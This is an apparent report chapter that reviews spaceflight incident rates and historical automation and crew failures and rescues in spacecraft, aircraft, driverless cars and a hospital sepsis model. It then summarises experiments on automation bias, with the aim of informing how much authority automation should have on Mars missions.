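People have flown with automation since 1961, so the flight record should help show how often something urgent goes wrong, who notices it and who fixes it. NASA has counted the urgent problems on Apollo and the International Space Station. Accidents and near misses add detail about how crews, controllers and software behaved.

### How often something urgent goes wrong

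*From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a talk by a scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, reports 33 incidents in the International Space Station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. It also reports 660 Class 2 alarms on the station, about 29 a year. A Class 2 alarm means that the crew or the ground must act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage. For the 11 crewed Apollo flights, it reports 362 anomalies, of which 35 were significant, or about three per mission.

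These numbers come from a 2021 analysis by Tina Panontin and colleagues at Ames. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) published them and explains that an anomaly needed an urgent response if it affected a critical system, used up an essential resource, or had an unknown cause and no set procedure. The 33 station incidents happened between 2002 and 2019. That is 1.8 a year over 18 years, so NASA's average probably covers a slightly longer period.

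One fault can set off many alarms, so the alarms do not represent 29 separate emergencies a year. When a cooling loop failed in 2013, over 30 alarms sounded in half an hour (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022, in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*).

At 1.7 incidents a year, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one is

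$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the average number a year and t is the time in years. For a six-month trip to Mars, this gives 57%. Valinia and colleagues put the likelihood during the transit at over 50%, and describe that as conservative. Over three years it is more than 99%.

The station's average rate of urgent incidents may be too low for a Mars mission. New equipment fails more often, and the station had 3 to 4 urgent incidents a year in its first six years. A Mars mission would end while its ship was still in this early phase, so Valinia and colleagues think it might have a similar rate, or 9 to 12 urgent incidents in three years. The average also omits spacewalks, which would raise it greatly, as Buckland, Parisi and colleagues note in *NASA's Identified Risks of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human Systems Integration*.

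It may also be too high. The station has a mass of over 400 tonnes, and astronauts spent more than a decade assembling it. A smaller ship would have fewer parts to fail, and NASA could test it near Earth for a year or two before sending it to Mars.

Apollo shows how poorly an incident rate can transfer from one vehicle to another. The 11 flights lasted about 104 days, with a significant incident every three days on average, about 70 times the station's rate. Part of the difference arises because NASA (2022) included incidents from a separate safety list in the Apollo figure. Apollo crews also spent much of their time launching, docking, landing and returning, when more can go wrong than in a quiet month in orbit. For Mars, it would be better to estimate a rate for each phase of the flight than to multiply one average by three years.

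### What mission control provides

Valinia and colleagues compared the space station's ground support with a possible Mars crew. They based the crew's figures on NASA's active astronauts and station training in 2021.

| | Ground team for the station | Four astronauts |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 85 | 4 |
| Combined experience | About 660 years on specific systems | About 91 years of relevant work |
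| Training | About 2 years to qualify as an operator, more to become a specialist | 2 years as candidates and about 2 more for the flight |
| Knowledge | One system each, in depth | 19 subjects, from electrical power to medicine |
| Practice | Constant | Skills may fade between training and flight |

Adding up years of experience somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 85 people do not all work on the same fault. Still, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues report in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* that an average station flight controller has about 12 years of relevant experience, including over seven at the console. The ground team also has more information than the crew. The station has over 300,000 sensors and can send about 30,000 readings to Earth every ten seconds, but the crew typically don't have access to the data that controllers monitor.

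Controllers also learn to prepare for the next worst failure while they deal with the current one. McTigue and colleagues describe a training exercise in which novice controllers lost a computer that relayed sensor data from the station's laboratory. They did not grasp what they had lost, so they put off restarting it. Their instructors then simulated a leak of toxic ammonia. The trainees could not see the leak in their data or isolate it, and the simulated crew would probably have died. An astronaut with general training could easily make the same mistake.

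In December 2013, experienced controllers dealt with a cooling failure on the International Space Station. Software had shut down one of the two external cooling loops because the loop had become too cold. If it had become any colder, water in a heat exchanger might have frozen and broken the barrier, letting ammonia into the cabin. But one loop cannot cool the whole station, so the shutdown meant that equipment could overheat.

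Controllers told the crew straight away that they were responding. They moved some equipment to the other loop, switched other equipment off and began restarting the pump, which they had to do within a few hours. The astronauts kept to their normal schedule and helped power down equipment at the end of their day. The cause was a valve about 30 degrees out of position. Nobody could see this directly because the station calculated the valve's position from the flow instead of measuring it. After trying to fix the problem for seven days, controllers decided that astronauts would have to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

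Vera and colleagues worked out how the first hour would go on a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth. If controllers spent 15 minutes on the problem, their first advice would reach the crew 55 minutes after the alarms, too late to help them choose what to switch off. It might still help with the valve, which controllers in 2013 began to troubleshoot within 90 minutes.

A human-systems integration architecture is the whole arrangement of crew, machines, ground experts, data and displays that keeps a mission running. If it is inadequate, the crew "will not be able to keep the vehicle alive", according to *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, by Buckland, Parisi and colleagues. NASA rates this risk as high for Mars missions and for lunar missions of more than 30 days. On shorter lunar missions, ground support can still handle most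 malfunctions. NASA now calls the risk one of Earth-independent human-systems operations, according to its *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*.

The strongest evidence for the rating is that crews relied heavily on mission control to deal with significant anomalies on 10 of the 11 Apollo missions. The NASA papers on the risk are not independent evidence, though, because they use the same counts and share several authors. Vera and colleagues also admit that the evidence is too limited to guide the choice of countermeasures. They argue that Mars missions need advances in AI, hardware, training and delayed help from Earth, and that none of these would be enough alone.

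### How aerospace software has failed

Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, analysed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. Of these, 31 involved spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles, 8 aircraft and 2 missiles, and the other 6 were well-known medical and commercial cases. She included an incident if software behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. Seven incidents killed people and 12 were close calls.

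| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output or stop? | Wrong output in 47 cases (85%), no output in 8 (15%) |
| Where did the error start? | Code or logic 58%, stored data 16%, sensor input 15%, commands 11% |
| Could extra code have prevented it? | Yes in 40% |
| Would a restart have cleared it? | Yes in 4 cases (7%) |
| Was it beyond what the team could reasonably have known? | Yes in 16% |

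The first row matters most for crew safety because wrong output may look normal, while a simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped. Before a shuttle flight in 2001, for example, engineers adjusted a number in the engine software in the wrong direction. The engines slightly underperformed on three flights before anyone found the cause. The crews reached their planned orbits, but a larger error might have shut an engine down early.

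Prokop's 85% is a share of known software incidents, most of them serious, so it is not comparable with the 10% that Hodson and colleagues suggested assuming for hardware. It is probably higher than the true share, since a computer that crashes and restarts harmlessly seldom gets into the literature. For the same reason, restarts probably work more often than 7% of the time. But a designer who prepares only for crashes would still miss most of the failures that did serious harm.

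Prokop attributes 10 of the 55 incidents to ordinary programming mistakes, and none to a compiler, operating system or programming language. Far more often, the programmers had not planned for a situation that arose. She concludes that writing a backup program in another language is less useful than giving it separate requirements and tests. A NASA review of software hazards (2026) found that different programmes share the same failure modes.

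Prokop made several of these judgements subjectively, and some cases are hard to classify. Leveson and Thomas blamed the loss of Mars Polar Lander on a missing requirement. Prokop wrote in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023) that the developers meant to include the protective logic but implemented it incorrectly, but in a later paper she classified the accident as a case of missing code.

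### Crews that saved a flight

In March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had just docked Gemini 8 with an uncrewed target vehicle when the joined craft began to roll. One of Gemini's thrusters had stuck on, probably because of an electrical short. The astronauts were out of radio contact and wrongly suspected the target vehicle, so they undocked. That made the spin worse, because the thruster was turning a much lighter craft. Gemini was now turning nearly once a second, and the astronauts had little time before they might black out. Without help from the ground, Armstrong switched off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry.

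During Apollo 11's descent in July 1969, unneeded radar data overloaded the lander's computer. The computer detected the problem itself, repeatedly raising alarms, restarting and dropping its less important tasks. Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did not know what the alarm codes meant, but controllers had studied them after calling an unnecessary abort in a simulation. Within about half a minute, they told the crew to continue. Armstrong then saw that automatic guidance was taking them towards a field of boulders. He steered past it and landed with less than a minute of fuel left, while the computer continued to steady the lander and control its engine.

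Ground teams did more in the next two cases. In September 1988, Soyuz TM-5 was returning two cosmonauts from the Mir space station when its engine shut down too early, and it did so again on a second attempt. Ground teams found that the computer was running a program left over from a docking several months before. They sent up new software, and the crew landed a day late. Prokop's account credits the ground teams with the recovery. According to some other accounts, the cosmonauts also stopped an automatic sequence that was about to jettison the engine they needed to get home.

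In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner was approaching the space station on its first crewed flight when software shut down five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters because they were not performing properly. Astronaut Barry Wilmore held the capsule's position by hand for the minutes it took controllers to restart four of the thrusters remotely, and the automatic system then completed the docking. Later tests on the ground suggested that overheating had made seals swell and restrict the propellant. NASA brought the capsule home without its crew because it could not be sure that the thrusters would work.

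Prokop's collection includes several less famous recoveries.

| Flight | What went wrong | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 5, 1965 | A programmer entered the Earth's rotation as 360° a day instead of 360.98° | Crew steered by hand to reduce the error, and landed 130 km short |
| Apollo 8, 1968 | An astronaut accidentally erased computer memory, so the computer had the wrong orientation | Crew corrected it with a prepared procedure |
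| Apollo 10, 1969 | The crew accidentally put a guidance switch in the wrong position, and the lunar module tumbled | Commander took manual control |
| Soyuz TMA-1, 2003 | The guidance system produced an undefined reading | Automation switched to a simpler re-entry, and the capsule landed 400 km short |

The Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 crews recovered from their own slips, whereas the software on Soyuz TMA-1 recovered without its crew's help by using the ballistic backup described earlier.

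Several of these rescues depended on quick conversation with Earth. When the Apollo 14 crew had trouble docking, they and the ground exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes, or one every 40 seconds on average, according to Valinia and colleagues. With Mars at its farthest from Earth, a crew there would have time for only two questions and answers in the same period. A designer who estimates r in the override model from crews with live support would therefore set it too high for Mars.

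### Accidents that people caused

In June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. Russian controllers wanted to test manual docking as a cheaper alternative to the usual automatic system. With the radar off, he had to judge the ship's distance and speed from a television picture in which Mir was hard to see against the clouds. His crewmates searched for the ship through the windows but saw it too late to avoid a collision.

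The Progress punctured one of Mir's modules, and air began to escape. The crew heard the alarm and felt the pressure change in their ears. They cut the cables that ran through the hatchway and sealed off the module before the pressure fell dangerously low. A human pilot had caused the leak, but the planners on the ground had given him a task he could hardly do safely with the information he had.

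SpaceShipTwo, a winged craft for short tourist flights to the edge of space, broke up on a test flight in October 2014. Its tail could tilt upwards to slow the craft on the way down. The co-pilot was supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it at about 0.8. Aerodynamic forces pushed the tail up, and the craft came apart within seconds, before anyone could correct the mistake. The co-pilot was killed and the pilot was seriously injured.

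The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the accident was the failure of the builder, Scaled Composites, to protect the craft against a single human error. An interlock that kept the tail locked at low speed could have prevented the accident. NASA's clause 4.3.3 might not have required one, because the co-pilot moved the lever intentionally but at the wrong time.

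Controllers on the ground make mistakes too. In 1988, a technician left a hyphen out of a command to Phobos 1, an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft on its way to Mars. The computer that checked such commands would probably have caught the error, but it was out of order, and he sent the command anyway. The command switched off the thrusters that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and the spacecraft ran out of power.

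### Failures of automation and shared computers

In June 2007, the computers in the Russian part of the space station shut down while the shuttle Atlantis was visiting. They controlled some life-support equipment and the thrusters that kept the station oriented. The designers had installed the computers in sets of three so that the system could keep working if one failed. But condensation had corroded a connection in a unit that monitored their power, and the resulting short circuit sent all of them the command to switch off. This was a common-cause failure, the kind the beta-factor model describes.

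Engineers first suspected electrical interference from a newly installed set of solar panels. The crew restored the computers after several days by bypassing the faulty unit with a cable. They had that much time because Atlantis could help hold the station steady and there was oxygen in reserve. A similar fault on a ship far from Earth, with no second vehicle, would leave the crew much less time.

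Starliner's first test flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. The capsule read the wrong time from its rocket, so its clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, it did not fire its engines when it should have and wasted propellant on small corrections. Controllers noticed within minutes, but communication problems delayed their commands. They got the capsule into a safe orbit, but by then it had too little propellant to reach the space station.

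NASA officials said afterwards that astronauts could have taken over and completed the burn. This is plausible, since the engines worked and the error was easy to see, but nobody tested it. While checking the rest of the software, engineers found a second error, which might have caused the capsule to collide with its service module after the two separated. They corrected it hours before landing. A crew would have had little chance of reacting to such a collision.

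In July 2021, Russia's new Nauka module docked with the space station. About three hours later, its thrusters began firing and turned the station. Russian officials blamed a software error that made the module carry out a command to back away. Controllers in Houston saw the station losing its orientation, but nobody could immediately order Nauka to stop, because its control link worked only over Russian ground stations. Thrusters on another Russian module and a docked cargo ship pushed back for about 45 minutes, until Nauka's thrusters stopped. By then the station had turned about one and a half times. The seven people on board could do little except follow instructions and check for damage.

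Automation has also saved crews. In October 2018, a side booster struck the core of a Soyuz rocket about two minutes after launch. The automatic escape system detected the failure and pulled the capsule away, and Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed safely. NASA's clause 4.7.1.3 requires this kind of automatic abort.

### What the record leaves out

We cannot estimate the override model's parameters from these cases. To estimate r, we would need a record of every dangerous automation failure that a crew could have corrected, including the ones they missed. For w, we would need a record of every flight on which a crew could have taken over by mistake, and almost all of those flights passed without incident.

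Very few flights are relevant to any one question. All six Apollo crews who landed on the Moon flew the last part of the descent by hand, and none crashed. By the earlier formula for trials without a failure, that record rules out only crash probabilities above 39%, at 95% confidence. The break-even value of w in the example with the more reliable automation was far lower, about 1 in 2,000, so the Apollo landings are too few to show whether manual control would make Starship safer.

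Journalists and astronauts retell dramatic rescues, but few people write about an automatic docking that went as planned. NASA's count of urgent incidents probably has a similar gap, because it covers problems that people had to diagnose and would leave out a fault that software fixed without help. Prokop's collection has the opposite bias, because it includes only cases in which software behaved badly. Someone who read only Prokop would probably want more manual control, while someone who read only about Mir and SpaceShipTwo would want less. NASA and its contractors could correct for both biases by recording every crew takeover and every automatic recovery, including the uneventful ones.

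The record contains almost nothing about trained models. None of Prokop's 55 entries mentions one, and Perseverance's AI-planned drives involved no crew. Prokop's finding about missing code may still apply, because an input unlike the training data resembles a situation no programmer planned for. Ordinary software sometimes stops when this happens, but a trained model usually produces an answer anyway. Wrong output may therefore make up a larger share of trained models' failures than the 85% in Prokop's sample. How often such failures would occur on a crewed spacecraft is unknown.

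## What accidents and rescues in aviation, driving and medicine show

People have travelled to space only a few hundred times, while airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Investigators therefore find unusual combinations of faulty automation and human error much sooner in aviation, and they can use flight recorders to reconstruct them second by second. Driving and medicine also have published failures of machine-learned components, which the spaceflight record lacks.

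### The Boeing 737 MAX and its assumptions about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on each, a false reading from one sensor had led software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When the angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) got too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later,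 MCAS moved the tail again.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had judged this risk. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but only partly for the last few.

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate wrongly. It rated this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice straight away and follow a memorised procedure that cuts power to the tail motor. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail without simulating a cause, so the test pilots had only one problem to recognise. In the accidents, the sensor fault also shook the captain's control column, which warns of a stall (a loss of lift), and set off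 alerts about speed and altitude.

Boeing assessed r, the crew's chance of recovery in the override model, under easier conditions than the real fault produced. The sensor fault both started the dangerous commands and made them harder to diagnose, which makes it a common-cause failure affecting the automation and its human backup.

The pilots on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight recovered by cutting the power to the tail motor after several MCAS commands and adjusting the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have cut the power, but the tail was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then acted again. An override that stops the automation but leaves its effects in place may not be enough.

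The NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which he left to the national investigations. Indonesia's final report traced the Lion Air reading to a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor. Ethiopia's 2022 report attributed the Ethiopian Airlines reading to an electrical fault. The American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and that the report should have covered the crew's performance more fully. In all of these accounts, one bad reading was enough to start the commands.

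Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA approved the software in November 2020 and required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

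France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed those minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed about 900 metres and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 3,000 metres a minute.

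The left display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the other two for about a minute at most. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually but hardly changed height if the pilot had not touched the controls. The crew's reaction to the handover therefore did more damage than the loss of airspeed readings.

Two features of the design made recovery harder. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but did not clearly alert the crew. The software also rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

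The BEA also studied 13 other incidents in which A330s and the related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings. All the aircraft stayed within their safe limits, but the BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem. These outcomes show that the fault was usually survivable, but they are not evidence that the planned backup worked. The co-pilots of flight 447 had never practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

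As with MCAS, the safety analysis had classed the loss of airspeed as "major" because it assumed that pilots would control the aircraft and quickly diagnose the fault. The BEA concluded that this assumption did not hold in the accident.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both in May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Both companies said they would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

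### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio, and one issues a command to climb while the other issues a command to descend.

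One air traffic controller was working alone while his colleague rested, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev was already descending when its TCAS ordered a climb. Learmount, reporting on the investigation for FlightGlobal, writes that the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds later, which may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending. A transcript in BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* shows that one crew member pointed out the order to climb and another replied, "He is guiding us down."

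The Boeing's crew obeyed their own TCAS and also descended. They told the controller they were descending 23 seconds after the first TCAS order, and the aircraft collided 13 seconds after that. All 71 people on both aircraft died. These times come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account.

TCAS is in the first grade on the scale of authority used earlier, because it only advises and pilots do the flying. Yet it protects people reliably only if both crews treat its advice as an order. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the system's design allows no response to such an order except following it. If one crew follows the controller and the other follows TCAS, the two aircraft can both climb or both descend.

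The BFU found the rules on this incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules told pilots to follow TCAS if it disagreed with a controller, but international rules did not cover the question. He also describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier between two aircraft carrying 677 people. There too, one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS.

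In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization told pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller says otherwise. A later version of the software was also better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft does not comply. A spacecraft crew would need a similar rule before launch. Near Mars, an instruction from Houston would already be out of date when it arrived, and the crew might have only seconds to choose between it and an onboard warning.

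### Systems that took over and saved people

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. According to Defence Blog, it works even if the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and the pilot can override it. It belongs to the fourth grade of authority.

The system combines the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

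A simplified calculation shows why it does not just warn the pilot. Suppose an F-16 is diving at an angle γ of 30 degrees, at a speed v of 200 metres per second. If rolling level takes one second, and the pull-up turns the aircraft with a net acceleration of 4g, the height it needs is about

$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{4g}(1-\cos\gamma) + m$$

where t is the time before the pull-up starts and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 50 metres, this is 100 + 137 + 50, or about 290 metres. If the system gave a warning and the pilot took two seconds to respond, it would have to start at about 490 metres. At that height, a pilot practising a dive might still be in full control, so there would be many unnecessary warnings.

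The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot's mission, and their third that it prevent collisions. They limited unwanted activations by making the system act so late that a pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up already.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, said in a post quoted by Defence Blog that the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. The post is several years old, so the total has probably grown. These are strong cases because the aircraft were on course to hit the ground. To calculate the system's overall benefit, we would also need to know how often it activated unnecessarily and how often it failed to prevent a crash.

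Aircraft and spacecraft can both lose cabin pressure, and a civilian system has now dealt with this hazard in flight. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that on 20 December 2025, Garmin's Emergency Autoland took over a Beechcraft King Air B200 automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low, and landed it at an airport near Denver. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but according to the article, they let the system finish the flight because of icing, poor visibility and mountainous terrain.

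This was Autoland's first use in a real emergency. The system is installed on more than 2,000 aircraft, according to AIN's *Content Archive* (2026), but most of them have never needed it. By the earlier formula for trials without a failure, one success rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. The landing shows that the system can work in bad weather, but evidence of its reliability has to come from certification tests.

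### A driverless car that waited too long

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its investigation in 2019.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

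The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary braking. That left only 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, braking firmly (at 7 metres per second squared) without the delay would have reduced the speed at impact from about 63 km/h to 25 km/h or less.

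Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS both used a delay to limit unwanted activation. Auto GCAS waits only as long as its recovery manoeuvre would still work. Uber's delay was fixed, so it could last until braking could no longer help.

The operator was supposed to be the backup, but she was watching a video on her phone. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations came from the manufacturer, but they suggest that a simple independent system could have compensated for the learned system's mistake. Uber later removed the one-second delay.

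Even stopping safely can be difficult for a driverless car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side collision, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is safe after most collisions, but it was dangerous in this one because the software did not register that she was under the car.

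### A hospital model that did worse elsewhere

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, an American medical records software company, offered hospitals a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis. The company had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

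| Result at the alarm threshold the team studied | Number |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alarm | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases with an alarm | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alarm | 1,709 (67%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 12% |

Epic objected that the team had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as the company recommended. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In a later study at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, and found that the original model did little better than chance. The model seemed to rely partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

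A crew could not follow Epic's advice, because four astronauts would never produce enough cases to train a model. The alarms would also be less reliable, because astronauts are much healthier than hospital patients. Suppose that a model with the same accuracy (it catches 33% of cases and gives false alarms for 17% of people without sepsis) checks a crew, and that one check in 1,000 involves a real case. Then

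$$P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.33 \times 0.001}{0.33 \times 0.001 + 0.17 \times 0.999} \approx 0.002$$

so only about one alarm in 500 would be correct. The crew might waste antibiotics, or learn to ignore the alarm.

Some medical assistants avoid part of this problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments in England that suggests diagnoses and tests using rules written by clinicians. Doctors can inspect its reasoning, which makes errors easier to trace, and they make the final decision. However, the rules could still be wrong for patients in weightlessness.

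### How far the cases apply to spacecraft

| Case | What is similar on a spacecraft | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One false reading could mislead a lander, and the crew would have little time to react | Regulators could ground nearly 400 aircraft after two crashes, while a new lander may meet a fault for the first time with a crew aboard |
| Air France 447 | A crew used to automation may suddenly have to fly by hand | The airliner could have flown on almost untouched for the first minute, but a lander close to the ground could not |
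| Überlingen | Controllers and an onboard system may disagree | Both crews could talk to the controller without delay |
| Auto GCAS | High acceleration can make a crew black out | An F-16 should stay away from the ground, while a lander has to reach it |
| Autoland | A leak can disable the crew | The aircraft had a runway nearby |
| Uber | A learned system may not recognise an unfamiliar object | A car can usually stop, while a lander that hovers burns fuel |
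| Sepsis model | A model may meet people unlike those in its training data | A hospital can order more tests or call a specialist |

Astronauts also train for far longer than an airline pilot takes to learn a new type of aircraft, but a crew on the way to Mars might not have practised a landing for months. A simulator on board would help if, unlike Boeing's tests, it reproduced the alarms that come with a real fault.

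### When machine authority protected people

The successful systems had a narrow task and guarded against a danger that was easy to define. Auto GCAS only has to calculate whether the aircraft can still clear the ground. Uber's software had to interpret an open road, and its designers could not list in advance every object and movement it might encounter.

The response also has to be fairly safe when it is unnecessary. An unneeded pull-up interrupts a training flight, and an unneeded Autoland activation lands the aircraft at an airport. MCAS lowered the nose soon after take-off, so a false activation was dangerous, and each repetition increased the danger.

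Good sensor data matter as much as the response. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, but the original MCAS software did not compare the two readings. People also need to know in advance when to obey the machine and when to override it. The rule that pilots must follow TCAS makes sense because both aircraft depend on coordinated manoeuvres, but the same rule applied to MCAS would have been fatal.

An automatic valve that seals a leaking section of a spacecraft could meet these conditions. It could close only when two pressure sensors agree, close only once, and let the crew reopen it. The designers would have to set its delay by how fast the air escapes, because a fixed delay could be too long for a large hole. They would also have to consider whether anyone is inside the section, because closing the valve on a false alarm could harm an astronaut asleep there without a spacesuit.

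## Experiments and surveys on how people work with automation

Accident investigators can show that a crew misunderstood its automation, but they can rarely say how much the misunderstanding contributed, because accidents have many causes. In a simulator, researchers can give two groups the same fault but different amounts of automation, then compare how the groups perform. Such experiments are also the most direct way to estimate r, the crew's chance of recovery in the override model.

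### How supervising a machine changes people

People who supervise a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system that did varying amounts of it for them. When the system failed, those who had relied on it fully took longer to make decisions than those who had worked manually. They had taken in the basic information about as well as the others but understood it less well.

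Automation's effect on people's awareness depends largely on what they do with the time it saves. Drivers of automated cars become less aware of their situation when they turn to other tasks, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014). A highly automated car lets them do other tasks, while a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road. The same problem would arise with the habitat's learned air controller. The controller is useful because it frees an astronaut to repair a pump, but an astronaut busy with the repair will not notice that carbon dioxide removal stopped an hour ago.

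Automation bias takes two forms. People overlook a problem because an automated system did not flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, produced both in a simple flight simulator with 80 students. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users took that action about 65% of the time.

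*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on software that helps doctors make decisions. Most studies showed that the software improved performance overall. But when it was wrong, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than doctors without it. Such software can therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while causing some that doctors would not otherwise have made.

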